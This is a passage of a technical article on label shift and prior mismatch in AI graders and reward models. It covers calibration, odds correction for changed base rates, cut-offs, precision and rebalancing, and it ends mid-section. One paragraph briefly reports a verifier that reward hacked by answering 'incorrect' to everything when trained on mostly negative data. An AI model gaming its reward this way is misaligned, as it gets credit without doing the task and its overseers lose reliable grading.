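# Label shift and prior mismatch in reward models and automated graders

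## What does a grader's score mean, and what is label shift?

A grader is an automated system that scores a language model's responses or marks them as pass or fail. AI developers use graders to pick the best of several answers, to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and to measure how often a model gets things right. Many graders are themselves language models trained on examples labeled "correct" or "incorrect". The share of correct examples in that training data often differs from the share among the responses the grader later scores. If only this share changes, statisticians call it label shift. Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem, because a diagnostic test can be used in a new population where the disease is rarer or more common.

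Graders go by several names. A verifier outputs either a verdict on whether a response is correct or a probability that it is. A reward model is a learned grader whose scores are used to select responses or train another model. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade responses. These categories overlap, since a verifier becomes a reward model when its scores are used to train another model.

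### One verifier and 100 solutions

Take a verifier that reads a math problem and a proposed solution and outputs a probability that the solution is correct. An early recipe comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The researchers sampled many solutions per problem, labeled each one by its final answer alone, and trained a model to judge correctness from those labels. At test time the verifier scored a fresh batch of solutions and the system returned the top one, a procedure now known as best-of-n. (A solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as correct under this scheme.)

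The training loss determines what a grader's score means. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which a sigmoid keeps the verifier's score s between 0 and 1 and the loss is binary cross-entropy. The loss for a response is −log s if the response is correct and −log(1 − s) if it is not. Suppose 100 training solutions are so similar that the verifier gives them all the same score, and 30 of them are correct. The total loss on those 100 is lowest when the score is 0.3. A well-trained verifier therefore outputs the fraction of similar solutions in its training data that were correct, so every score depends on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions in that data.

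The policy is the model that writes the solutions, and the base rate is the share of its responses that are truly correct. The base rate depends on both the policy and the set of problems. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "pass rate" and estimates it for each problem from 64 sampled responses. A policy can have a base rate of 20% across a set of problems while its rates on individual problems range from 0 to 100%.

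The table below has invented numbers for 100 responses from a policy with a base rate of 20%. The last two columns give the scores of two verifiers, A and B.

| Responses | Correct | Incorrect | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 3 | 27 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 1 | 39 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| **100** | **20** | **80** | | |

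We have to choose a cut-off to turn A's scores into verdicts. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) gives 0.5 as the usual choice for process reward models, which score a solution step by step. With that cut-off, A passes the ten responses in the top row and fails the other 90.

- The true positive rate (TPR, or sensitivity) is the share of correct responses that pass: 8 of 20, or 0.40.
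- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that pass: 2 of 80, or 0.025. Specificity is 1 − FPR, here 0.975.
- Youden's J is TPR − FPR, here 0.375. A grader that passes responses at random has J = 0 and a perfect one has J = 1.
- Precision is the share of passed responses that are truly correct: 8 of 10, or 0.80.
- AUC is the probability that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. Counting a tie as half a win, the correct response wins 1,385 of them, so the AUC is 0.87. No cut-off enters the calculation.
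- Expected calibration error (ECE) compares scores with frequencies. In the form that Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, set out, one sorts n responses into bins by score and computes Σ (|B|/n) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|, where acc(B) is the share correct in bin B and conf(B) the average score there. With each row as a bin, every gap is zero for A, and so is its ECE.

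TPR and FPR are each computed from one class only, so they don't depend on the mix of the two classes, and neither do J and AUC. Precision does depend on the base rate, because it divides true positives by the sum of true and false positives, which come from different classes. Accuracy has the same weakness. Grader A is right on 86 of the 100 responses, but a grader that failed every response would be right on 80.

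Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show how much this can matter when a team picks an LLM judge. On a set of 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which violated a content policy, one judge caught 76% of the violations at a specificity of 0.85, and a second caught 57% at a specificity of 0.92. The second judge had higher accuracy, precision and F1 (a blend of precision and TPR), but the first had a higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. The paper recommends choosing by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges identically. That seems right for comparing how often different models misbehave, which is the paper's purpose. It is less obviously right for someone who wants to train on the passed responses and needs them to be clean, because that person cares about precision and has to specify the base rate.

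### Calibration and discrimination

Verifier B ranks the 100 responses in the same order as A, so its AUC is also 0.87, and best-of-n would keep the same response with either verifier. In classification terms, A and B have the same discrimination.

They differ in calibration, which is how closely scores match the frequency of correct responses. B gives 20 responses a score of 0.73, but only eight of them (40%) are correct. Averaging the gaps between score and frequency across B's four rows, weighted by row size, gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17. Using B's average score to estimate the base rate would give 37%, when the true rate is 20%.

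The two properties are separate. A grader that assigned 0.2 to every response in the table would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but useless for choosing between responses, with an AUC of 0.5.

With the cut-off at 0.5, B passes 30 responses, 16 correct and 14 incorrect. Its TPR is 0.80, its FPR 0.175, its precision 0.53 and its J 0.625. B's J is far higher than A's, even though the two sets of scores carry the same information, and lowering A's cut-off to 0.3 reproduces all of B's verdicts. J therefore depends on both the grader and the cut-off, and comparing two graders at 0.5 can amount to comparing their scales.

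B's scores are calibrated too, but for a population with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses. The top row contains 40% of the correct responses and 2.5% of the incorrect ones, so in that population 0.40/(0.40 + 0.025) = 94% of the responses in the row would be correct, which is B's score. The other rows work out the same way. Training on a 1:1 mix would produce B, and training on the policy's own responses, 20% of which are correct, would produce A. (In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), their scores differ by the same constant in every row.) No single set of scores can be calibrated for both populations. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines calibration with respect to a given sample, and a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated for two samples whose base rates differ in this way. A claim that a verifier is calibrated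 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population.

Prior mismatch is the gap between the base rate built into a grader's scores and the base rate in the data it grades. For B in the table, these rates are 50% and 20%.

### Three ways a population can change

Let x stand for a problem and a response, and y for the label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Let p describe the training population and q the population the grader is used on. Any joint distribution of x and y can be written as p(y)p(x|y) or as p(x)p(y|x), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes from p to q.

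- Label shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y). Correct responses become more or less common, but they look as correct responses did before, and so do incorrect ones.
- Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x). Different responses arrive, and any given response is as likely to be correct as it ever was.
- Concept shift: q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). The same response now has a different chance of counting as correct. In the strict version of Damke and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift*, p(x) also stays put.

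The table of 100 responses shows the difference between label shift and covariate shift. Label shift multiplies every count in a *column* by the same factor. For example, there might be twice as many correct responses, spread over the four rows in the same proportions as before. This changes the share of correct responses in every row, so A is no longer calibrated. Covariate shift, in its simplest form, multiplies the counts in a *row*. If more responses land in the 0.40 row, 40% of them are still correct, and A stays calibrated without adjustment.

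Concept shift would occur if a new grading guideline required a full proof where a correct final answer used to be enough. No arithmetic on the old scores can correct for that. In extreme cases, according to the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, one can hardly do better than to collect new labels and train again.

Other names for label shift include prior probability shift, prior shift, target shift and class-prior change. The standard example is medical. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the likely explanation is an outbreak, and the true rate is probably above 5% because the classifier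 still uses the old prior. An outbreak raises the probability that a patient with a cough has pneumonia without changing the probability that a patient with pneumonia has a cough.

It can be confusing that p(y|x) changes when what makes a solution correct has not. González and colleagues note that assuming a fixed p(y|x) looks sensible at first glance. The intuition is stronger than usual for graders, because the full text of a math problem and a solution determines whether the solution is correct, whoever wrote it. Dive into Deep Learning points out that when the label is deterministic, the covariate-shift condition holds automatically, and can hold at the same time as label shift.

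No real grader perfectly determines correctness from the full text. It relies on a summary z of the text, either its internal features or its final score, and responses with the same z can differ in correctness, as the 20 responses in the second row of the table do. The fraction of responses with a given z that are correct depends on how many correct and incorrect responses the policy produces, so p(y|z) changes with the base rate even though p(y|x) does not. A perfect grader would have no prior mismatch because it would never give correct and incorrect responses the same z.

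A correction that uses only scores needs a weaker assumption than label shift in the texts. It needs only the score distributions for correct and incorrect responses to stay the same. Label shift in the texts guarantees this because, as Damke and Hüllermeier note, if p(x|y) is fixed then so is p(z|y) for every summary z computed from x. Lipton and colleagues prove the version for verdicts, which says that TPR and FPR stay the same as in the training population. The converse does not hold, since texts can change a good deal in style without changing the score distributions for correct and incorrect responses.

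### Does the label cause the text?

The usual argument for expecting p(x|y) to stay the same when p(y) changes is causal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how common the cause is, so a change in one is no reason to think the other changed too. The paper calls prediction anticausal when a model infers a cause from its effect. For example, a person intends to write a 7, the intention produces an image, and a classifier infers the intended digit from the image. Here y causes x, so p(x|y) is the mechanism and should stay the same when p(y) changes.

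Examples are often medical because diseases and symptoms fit the pattern. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) adds plant and animal species, whose specimens look the same while their numbers vary with place and season. According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), a classifier remains usable when only prevalence changes, but a symptom loses its value for detection if the shift affects how the disease produces it. A real shift can change both prevalence and how the disease produces symptoms.

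The causal direction is less clear for written answers. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) sorts language tasks by whether the text or the label came first. If someone annotated an existing text, the text is the cause and the label is the effect. In grading, a policy writes a solution and a checker then compares the solution's answer with the reference. By this rule, grading is causal prediction, and covariate shift would be the natural assumption.

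The causal direction can also be read the other way. Whether the policy has found a valid method is, loosely speaking, settled before most of the solution is written, and it affects both the text and the outcome. Jin and colleagues allow for this kind of ambiguity. They class intent detection as anticausal if the author stated the intent before writing, and as causal if other people annotated it later. If we treat having found a valid method as the disease, label shift is a reasonable first model. It is still an approximation, because a solution can be wrong through an arithmetic slip, a misread question or an invented theorem, and the proportions of these errors can change.

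González and colleagues describe a case where the correct class is a mixture of two clusters and one cluster grows. The base rate rises, but p(x|y = 1) changes too, so this is not label shift. The same thing can happen in grading when a policy gets better at geometry but not at algebra. More of its responses are correct, and a larger share of the correct ones are geometry. If the verifier accepts correct geometry responses less often than correct algebra responses, its TPR falls. González and colleagues also note that it is hard to verify in practice that p(x|y) stays the same. Zhou and colleagues found direct evidence of trouble in grading, where stronger policies make errors that verifiers are less likely to catch.

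Label shift holds by construction when someone samples at random from the correct responses and separately at random from the incorrect ones, in any ratio they choose. Damke and Hüllermeier give an example from epidemiology, the case-control study, in which researchers choose how many sick and healthy participants to include.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Rebalancing a grader's training data to 1:1 is the machine-learning equivalent of a case-control study. In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote four solutions to each of 7,500 math problems, and GPT-4o wrote four verifications of each solution. The researchers dropped verifications that reached the wrong verdict, then sampled the rest so that "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts were equally common. The sampling step is pure label shift, but the filter before it also removes every solution that GPT-4o misjudged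 all four times, and those solutions are presumably the deceptive ones.

*Critique to Verify* (2025) gives a practical reason for balancing the data. When a verifier was trained with reinforcement learning on about 75% negative examples, it ended up reward hacking, which means it collected reward without doing the task. Such data makes this easy, because a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is right about three times out of four. Resampling to equal numbers of positive and negative examples solved the problem.

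A second source is the policy that supplied the training solutions. The usual recipe, set out in *V-STaR* (2024), is to sample several candidates per problem from a particular model and label them, so the verifier's training data reflects that model's base rate of correct solutions. If the verifier is then used to grade a stronger or weaker policy, that base rate is wrong. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* avoids this by training on the generator's own samples, drawn by the same procedure as at inference. The problems can still differ, though. Single responses from that generator were right about 70% of the time on the benchmark MATH500, and a harder set of questions would lower that figure.

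Pooled data can hide large differences between sources in the share of positive examples. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a proposed error in a proof is serious enough to reject the proof. Of its 1,687 training examples, 46% are positive, which looks close to balanced. But the share is 26% for Putnam competition problems, 70% and 83% for two other sources, and 91% for the Open Proof Corpus. A model that can recognize a proof's source could learn a different prior for each, none of them close to 46%.

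People over-collect hard examples because they are valuable. For the dataset in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the researchers ranked sampled solutions with their current best process reward model and sent labelers the highest-scoring ones that had a wrong final answer. The vast majority of labels from that phase are for incorrect solutions. Small-scale ablations suggested that the strategy improved the grader despite the imbalance, so it may well be worthwhile. But besides making incorrect solutions more common, the strategy selects ones that are more convincing than the policy's typical mistakes, so the label shift assumption no longer holds. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* similarly discards examples on which all five of the base model's verdicts were already right.

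*SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark of scientific answers that favors cases on which five language models disagreed with one another, but its training set leaves out cases with substantial disagreement. A score on that benchmark measures how well the verifier grades contested answers, which will be less common in a typical stream of responses.

Test sets are often balanced too. For each problem, Zhou and colleagues selected eight of each policy's 64 responses, four correct and four incorrect where possible. They report TPR, specificity and balanced accuracy, which this balancing does not distort. Precision or ECE computed on the same eight responses would apply to a policy that solves half of its problems, even if the real policy solves more or fewer.

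The last source is the policy's own improvement. If a verifier learned from a policy with a 20% base rate, its scores still reflect that rate after the policy has reached 60%. Fresh data helps. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) takes its verification examples from the model being trained, so the mix of correct and incorrect solutions can follow the model as it improves. *CoVerRL* (2026) also trains the generator and verifier together, but it balances the positive and negative verification samples. Its verifier therefore keeps learning from a 1:1 mix however good the generator becomes, and once the generator is right more than half the time, every further gain widens the mismatch.

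## What does a change in base rate do to scores, thresholds and precision?

When a verifier trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses gives a response a score of 0.8, the response has an 80% chance of being correct only if half of all the responses being scored are correct. The chance is 31% if the policy gets 10% of its answers right, and 97% if it gets 90% right. Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives the exact figure for any score and any pair of training and deployment base rates.

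### Correcting the odds

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4, because 0.8/0.2 = 4. Let π_train be the base rate in the training data and π_deployed the base rate where the grader is used. If the grader is calibrated on its training population, Bayes' rule says that for any score s

s/(1 − s) = [p(s | correct) / p(s | incorrect)] × [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the score is among correct responses than among incorrect ones. The second is the prior odds. Label shift changes the prior odds and leaves the likelihood ratio alone, so the correction is to divide out the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones. Writing s′ for the corrected score,

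s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) × [π_deployed / (1 − π_deployed)] ÷ [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

A score of 0.8 from a grader trained at a 50% base rate corresponds to odds of 4, and the training prior odds are 1. At a deployed base rate of 10%, the new prior odds are 1/9, so the corrected odds are 4/9 and the corrected score is 0.31. At a deployed base rate of 90%, the corrected odds are 4 × 9 = 36 and the corrected score is 0.97.

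*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves an equivalent formula. Elkan points out that the formula doesn't require the probability of a particular example within each class, which would be hopeless to estimate for a page of mathematics. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, and the score already contains it. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives the same correction in a form that also works for more than two classes. It multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, 0.8 × (0.1/0.5) = 0.16 and 0.2 × (0.9/0.5) = 0.36, and 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) is again 0.31. Recent work such as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still uses these ratios, either to update a classifier's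 probabilities or to weight examples when retraining it.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Label shift adds one constant to the log-odds of every response, here −2.2 for a move from 50% to 10%. The same constant changes some probabilities much more than others:

| Score from a grader trained at 50% | Corrected for a 10% base rate | Corrected for a 90% base rate |
|---|---|---|
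| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.994 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.999 |

A score already near 0 barely changes when the base rate falls, and the same is true of a score near 1 when the base rate rises. When the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, the score that drops the most is 0.75, which becomes 0.25.

All of this assumes that the grader was calibrated on its training population. Suppose it was overconfident and gave 0.94 to responses that were correct 80% of the time. At a 10% base rate, the formula converts 0.94 to 0.64, but the true figure is 0.31, which the formula would have given if the score had been 0.80.

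The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by a constant. It can't replace the prior correction, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and stays at 0.5 whatever the constant. Alexandari and colleagues found that image classifiers' average predictions could still be well off the true class proportions after temperature scaling, and that adding a bias term for each class greatly reduced this gap. With two classes, their method becomes Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds. The slope deals with overconfidence, and the intercept can absorb a change in base rate.

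### Rankings stay the same, cut-offs move

Adding a constant to every log-odds doesn't change which of two responses has the higher score, so any such correction leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, as it did for verifiers A and B. AUC therefore can't reveal a prior mismatch. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that AUC describes the ideally calibrated version of a set of scores, so it can overstate how reliable the actual scores are.

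The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the constant is the same for all the responses being ranked. Suppose the base rate is 10% on a hard problem and 90% on an easy one, and label shift holds for each problem separately. A score of 0.8 on the hard problem corresponds to a 0.31 probability of being correct, while a score of 0.4 on the easy one corresponds to 0.86. The order stays the same within each problem but can reverse across problems, which matters if someone pools the responses and keeps the top-scoring 10%.

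Cut-offs are more fragile. If passing an incorrect response costs C_FP and failing a correct one costs C_FN, it pays to pass a response when its true chance of being correct is above

τ = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

(Elkan gives a more general version that allows for costs or benefits from correct decisions, as do Flores and colleagues.) τ depends only on the costs, not on the base rate. But when the base rate changes, the grader's uncorrected score no longer equals the true chance that a response is correct, so the cut-off on that score has to move. For a grader trained at a base rate of 50%, with equal costs, the right cut-off is exactly 1 − π_deployed, which is 0.9 at a deployed base rate of 10% and 0.1 at 90%. If passing an incorrect response is three times as costly as failing a correct one, τ is 0.75 and the two cut-offs become 0.96 and 0.25.

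Saerens and colleagues measured how much correcting for a changed base rate improves accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with 500 examples of each class, then tested it at nine base rates from 10% to 90%, averaging over ten runs. Correcting the outputs with the true base rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% at the 10% base rate and from 88.5% to 92.0% at 90%, but made almost no difference between 40% and 60%. So correcting a moderate mismatch may not be worth much effort if only accuracy matters, though the fall in errors from 9.9% to 6.0% at the 10% base rate is not trivial.

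Elkan's paper also gives a rule for choosing a training mix to match a desired cut-off. Multiplying the number of negative examples by τ/(1 − τ) makes a cut-off of 0.5 behave like a cut-off of τ on the original data. If 20% of a team's responses are correct and it discards three quarters of the incorrect ones to get a 1:1 mix, the multiplier is 1/4, so τ is 0.2. By keeping the default cut-off of 0.5, the team is acting as if failing a correct response were four times as bad as passing an incorrect one. I doubt many teams that rebalance their data intend this.

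Knowing the range in which the base rate falls can be enough. Flores and colleagues note that good decisions at one cut-off only require scores to fall on the correct side of it. If the base rate could be anywhere in a range, they add, the scores need to be calibrated over the corresponding range of cut-offs. For the grader trained at 50%, with equal costs and a deployed base rate known to be between 10% and 30%, the cut-offs range from 0.7 to 0.9. Miscalibrated scores below 0.7 would do no harm as long as they stayed below the cut-off.

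### How large is the calibration error?

Even the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one for the original data, needs a correction after label shift. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates this with two classes whose split changes from 50/50 to 20/80.

The expected calibration error has a simple formula for a grader that was calibrated in training. Let m₁ be the mean score of correct responses, m₀ the mean score of incorrect ones, and D = m₁ − m₀.

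1. Calibration in training makes the overall mean score equal to the base rate, so π_train·m₁ + (1 − π_train)·m₀ = π_train. Substituting m₁ = m₀ + D gives m₀ = π_train(1 − D).
2. Label shift leaves m₁ and m₀ unchanged. The mean score in deployment is therefore m₀ + π_deployed·D, which equals π_train(1 − D) + π_deployed·D.
3. Subtracting the true base rate, π_deployed, leaves (π_train − π_deployed)(1 − D).
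4. If the base rate has fallen, no score is too low, and if it has risen, no score is too high. The errors never cancel, so the average size of the error is the size of the average error.

The result is

ECE = |π_deployed − π_train| × (1 − D)

and it holds however one draws the score bins. For verifier B from the table of 100 responses, which was calibrated for a base rate of 50% and used at 20%, the mean scores are 0.72 and 0.28. D is 0.44, and the formula gives 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.17, the value found earlier by adding up the rows.

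A change in base rate causes less calibration error when the grader discriminates better, because its scores depend less on the prior. A grader that can't tell responses apart gives everything a score of π_train, so D is zero and the whole change in base rate shows up as calibration error. A perfect grader gives every correct response 1 and every incorrect response 0, and adding a finite constant to the log-odds doesn't change those scores. When the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, the ECE is 0.40 at D = 0, 0.20 at D = 0.5 and 0.04 at D = 0.9.

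Unlike AUC, D depends on the scale of the scores. Verifiers A and B rank responses identically, but D is 0.37 for A and 0.44 for B. An overconfident grader can also have a large D just because its scores are too close to 0 and 1. The formula doesn't apply in that case, because the grader was never calibrated.

A small ECE can accompany a large relative error when correct responses are rare. Take a grader with D = 0.9, trained on data where 50% of responses are correct and used where only 1% are. Its ECE is 0.049, which many people would consider good. But its mean score is 0.059, about six times the policy's actual success rate.

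Computing the ECE this way needs labels from the training population, to measure D, but none from the deployed population. It also needs the deployed base rate, which may itself have to be estimated. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) develops a more general estimator for the same situation, covering multiple classes, and notes that related work had relied on labels from the deployed population, which are often unavailable in practice.

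### Precision of a pass/fail verdict

Many LLM judges give only a verdict. The same odds calculation applies, with the verdict as the evidence in place of the score. A pass is TPR/FPR times as common among correct responses as among incorrect ones, so

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the base rate of whatever responses the judge is grading. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an example judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. Its likelihood ratio is 3. For 1,000 responses at three base rates, it would produce these results:

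| Base rate | Correct responses passed | Incorrect responses passed | Precision | Share of failed responses that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 270 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 450 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 810 | 30 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The judge has the same error rates on correct and on incorrect responses in all three rows. At a base rate of 10%, three out of four passes are mistakes, because most responses are incorrect and the judge passes some of them. This is a problem for anyone who collects passed responses as training data. At 90%, a pass is nearly always right, but more than half of the responses the judge fails are correct, which is a problem for anyone who collects failures as examples of bad reasoning.

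Base rates can be far below 10%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a screening of 700 conjectures marked as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system and then human experts sifted the results, and 13 conjectures counted as addressed, eight of them because a solution already existed in the literature. According to the paper, 13/700 is not a success rate for proofs, because it mixes solving with searching and some of the "open" labels were out of date. Still, it roughly shows how rare good answers were in that exercise. At a base rate of 2%, the example judge would have a precision of 6%. Restoring precision to 0.75 with the same TPR would require cutting the FPR from 30% to about 0.6%.

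If a grader outputs scores rather than only verdicts, another option is to raise the cut-off and accept a lower TPR. For verifier B at a base rate of 20%, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 increases precision from 0.53 to 0.80 but halves the TPR.

### The base-rate warning and balanced test sets

Psychologists ran into this problem long before there were LLM judges. In the classic paper *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test for classifying patients is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates would alone. If 90% of patients don't have a condition, a test has to be right more than 90% of the time. They complained that base rates were "virtually never reported", which made most tests difficult or impossible to evaluate. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities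 in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had also noticed colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy. The same mistake in grading is to read a TPR of 0.9 as a 90% chance that a passed response is correct.

The example judge fails Meehl and Rosen's test in two of the three rows. It is 72% accurate at a base rate of 10% and 88% accurate at 90%, while a constant verdict would be 90% accurate in both. It beats a constant verdict only when its passes and its fails are each more likely to be right than wrong, which for this judge means base rates between 25% and 87.5%. The neural network that Saerens and colleagues trained on balanced data had the same problem. At the 90% base rate, its uncorrected accuracy was 88.5%, worse than always choosing the common class, but correcting for the base rate raised it above 90%. In *Severe Class Imbalance*, Drummond and Holte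 set a similar standard for machine-learning classifiers and argue that better algorithms won't be enough to meet it when one class is very rare.

A 1:1 test set hides these effects. The example judge's balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.80 at every base rate. On a balanced test set, its ordinary accuracy is also 0.80 and its precision is 0.75. A developer couldn't tell from these numbers alone that precision will be 0.25 on a policy that is right 10% of the time. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing judges because it doesn't depend on the base rate, but for the same reason it can't show how likely a particular pass is to be correct.

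A grader with very high balanced accuracy can still have low precision when few responses are correct. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders that compare a response with a reference answer, using one correct and one incorrect response to each of 1,000 questions. The best grader, gpt-oss-120b, was right 95.85% of the time. If all its errors were correct responses that it marked wrong, its precision would be 100% at any base rate. If they were all incorrect responses that it marked correct, its precision would be 92% on the benchmark and only 57% at a base rate of 10%. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so a benchmark of this kind needs to report TPR and FPR separately.

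The harder version of the benchmark has 291 correct responses and 709 incorrect ones, so a grader that marked every response incorrect would be 70.9% accurate. Twelve of the 21 prompted language models did worse. Some of the drop from the balanced version reflects harder cases, since Yan and colleagues picked ones on which strong models disagreed. This selection breaks the label shift assumption. But even without such selection, accuracies at different base rates are hard to compare, as Flores and colleagues caution. The accuracy of the rule-based checker math-verify rose from 67% on the balanced set to 76% on the hard one. A strict checker that passed 45% of correct responses and 11% of incorrect ones on both sets would have the same two accuracies, with no improvement in its grading.

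Balanced test sets can also lead developers to choose the wrong cut-off. On a 1:1 mix, verifier B is 81% accurate with a cut-off of 0.5 and 69% accurate with a cut-off of 0.8, so a developer tuning on that mix would choose 0.5. At a base rate of 10%, the 0.8 cut-off is 92% accurate, while the 0.5 cut-off is 82% accurate, which is worse than the 90% accuracy of failing every response.

The remedy is simple if the deployed base rate is known. Flores and colleagues reweight the test examples, giving each correct response a weight of π_deployed/π_test and each incorrect one (1 − π_deployed)/(1 − π_test), where π_test is the test set's own base rate. For a 1:1 test set and a deployed rate of 10%, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, and the example judge's precision comes out at 0.25, the correct value for that base rate. The reweighted figure can be noisy, because at low base rates it depends heavily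 on a few false positives. Suppose a grader with a TPR of 0.9 passes 10 of 1,000 incorrect test responses. Its estimated precision at a base rate of 1% is 48%. Chance alone could easily have made the number of false positives 5 or 15, and the estimate would then have been 65% or 38%.

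## Does rebalancing the training labels trade calibration for discrimination?

Rebalancing the training labels rarely improves discrimination, but it worsens calibration when it moves the training mix away from the mix the grader will be used on. In a correctly specified logistic model with plenty of data, rebalancing does not improve discrimination at all, and studies of clinical prediction models found almost no improvement in practice. The main exception is a verifier trained by reinforcement learning to give pass/fail verdicts. An unbalanced mix can teach such a verifier to give the same answer to everything, and balancing the data prevents this.

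### Why a logistic model only shifts

Suppose the true log-odds that a response is correct are α + β·x, where x is a list of features of the response, β is a list of weights and α is a constant called the intercept. A team discards incorrect responses at random, keeping each with probability k. For any given x, the number of correct responses stays the same and the number of incorrect ones falls to k times what it was. The odds are therefore divided by k, and the log-odds become

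α − log k + β·x

Moving from a base rate of 20% to a 1:1 mix raises the intercept by log 4, or 1.39. The weights and the AUC are unchanged, but every score is too high for the original population. Duplicating correct responses or giving them more weight in the loss has the same effect.

The argument for logistic regression on fixed features also applies to a language model with a scoring head, because a network flexible enough to learn the original log-odds can also learn them with a constant added.

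This assumes unlimited data. With limited data, the noise in the estimated weights is roughly proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect examples. For 100 correct and 900 incorrect responses the sum is 0.011. Discarding 800 of the incorrect ones raises it to 0.020, so undersampling should make the ranking slightly worse. Duplicating the correct responses doesn't help, because copies contain no new information.

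The result changes when training compute is the limit. A team that can check final answers automatically may have 100,000 labeled solutions but only enough compute to train on 1,000. A random 1,000 at a 10% base rate gives the same 0.011 as before, but 500 of each class gives 0.004. Balancing improves the ranking here because it doesn't reduce the number of examples the team can train on.

### A grader that can't learn everything

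Rebalancing can also change the ranking when a grader lacks the capacity to represent the true log-odds, because the training mix then determines which errors cost the most. Take an extremely limited verifier that can use only one of two checks. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Strict check | Loose check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct responses that pass | 25% | 80% |
| Share of incorrect responses that pass | 0% | 35% |
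| AUC | 0.625 | 0.725 |
| Lowest log loss at a 10% base rate | 0.264 | 0.287 |
| Lowest log loss at a 50% base rate | 0.598 | 0.585 |

Training on the natural mix, where 10% of responses are correct, selects the strict check because its loss is lower. Training on a 1:1 mix selects the loose check, which has better discrimination, with an AUC 0.10 higher. But at the natural base rate, only 20% of the responses that pass the loose check are correct, compared with all of those that pass the strict one. The losses in the table already assume that the scores are perfectly calibrated for each base rate, so recalibrating the loose check can't reduce its loss to that of the strict check at 10%.

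It's unclear how often large language models are limited in this way. It's more plausible for a small grader, or one trained for only a few steps.

### What clinical researchers found

Medical researchers have tested rebalancing more directly than anyone working on graders, because many diseases are rare and many prediction models use resampled data. The usual methods are random undersampling of the common class, random oversampling of the rare class, and SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. In these studies the rare class is usually the disease, which corresponds to a correct response in grading.

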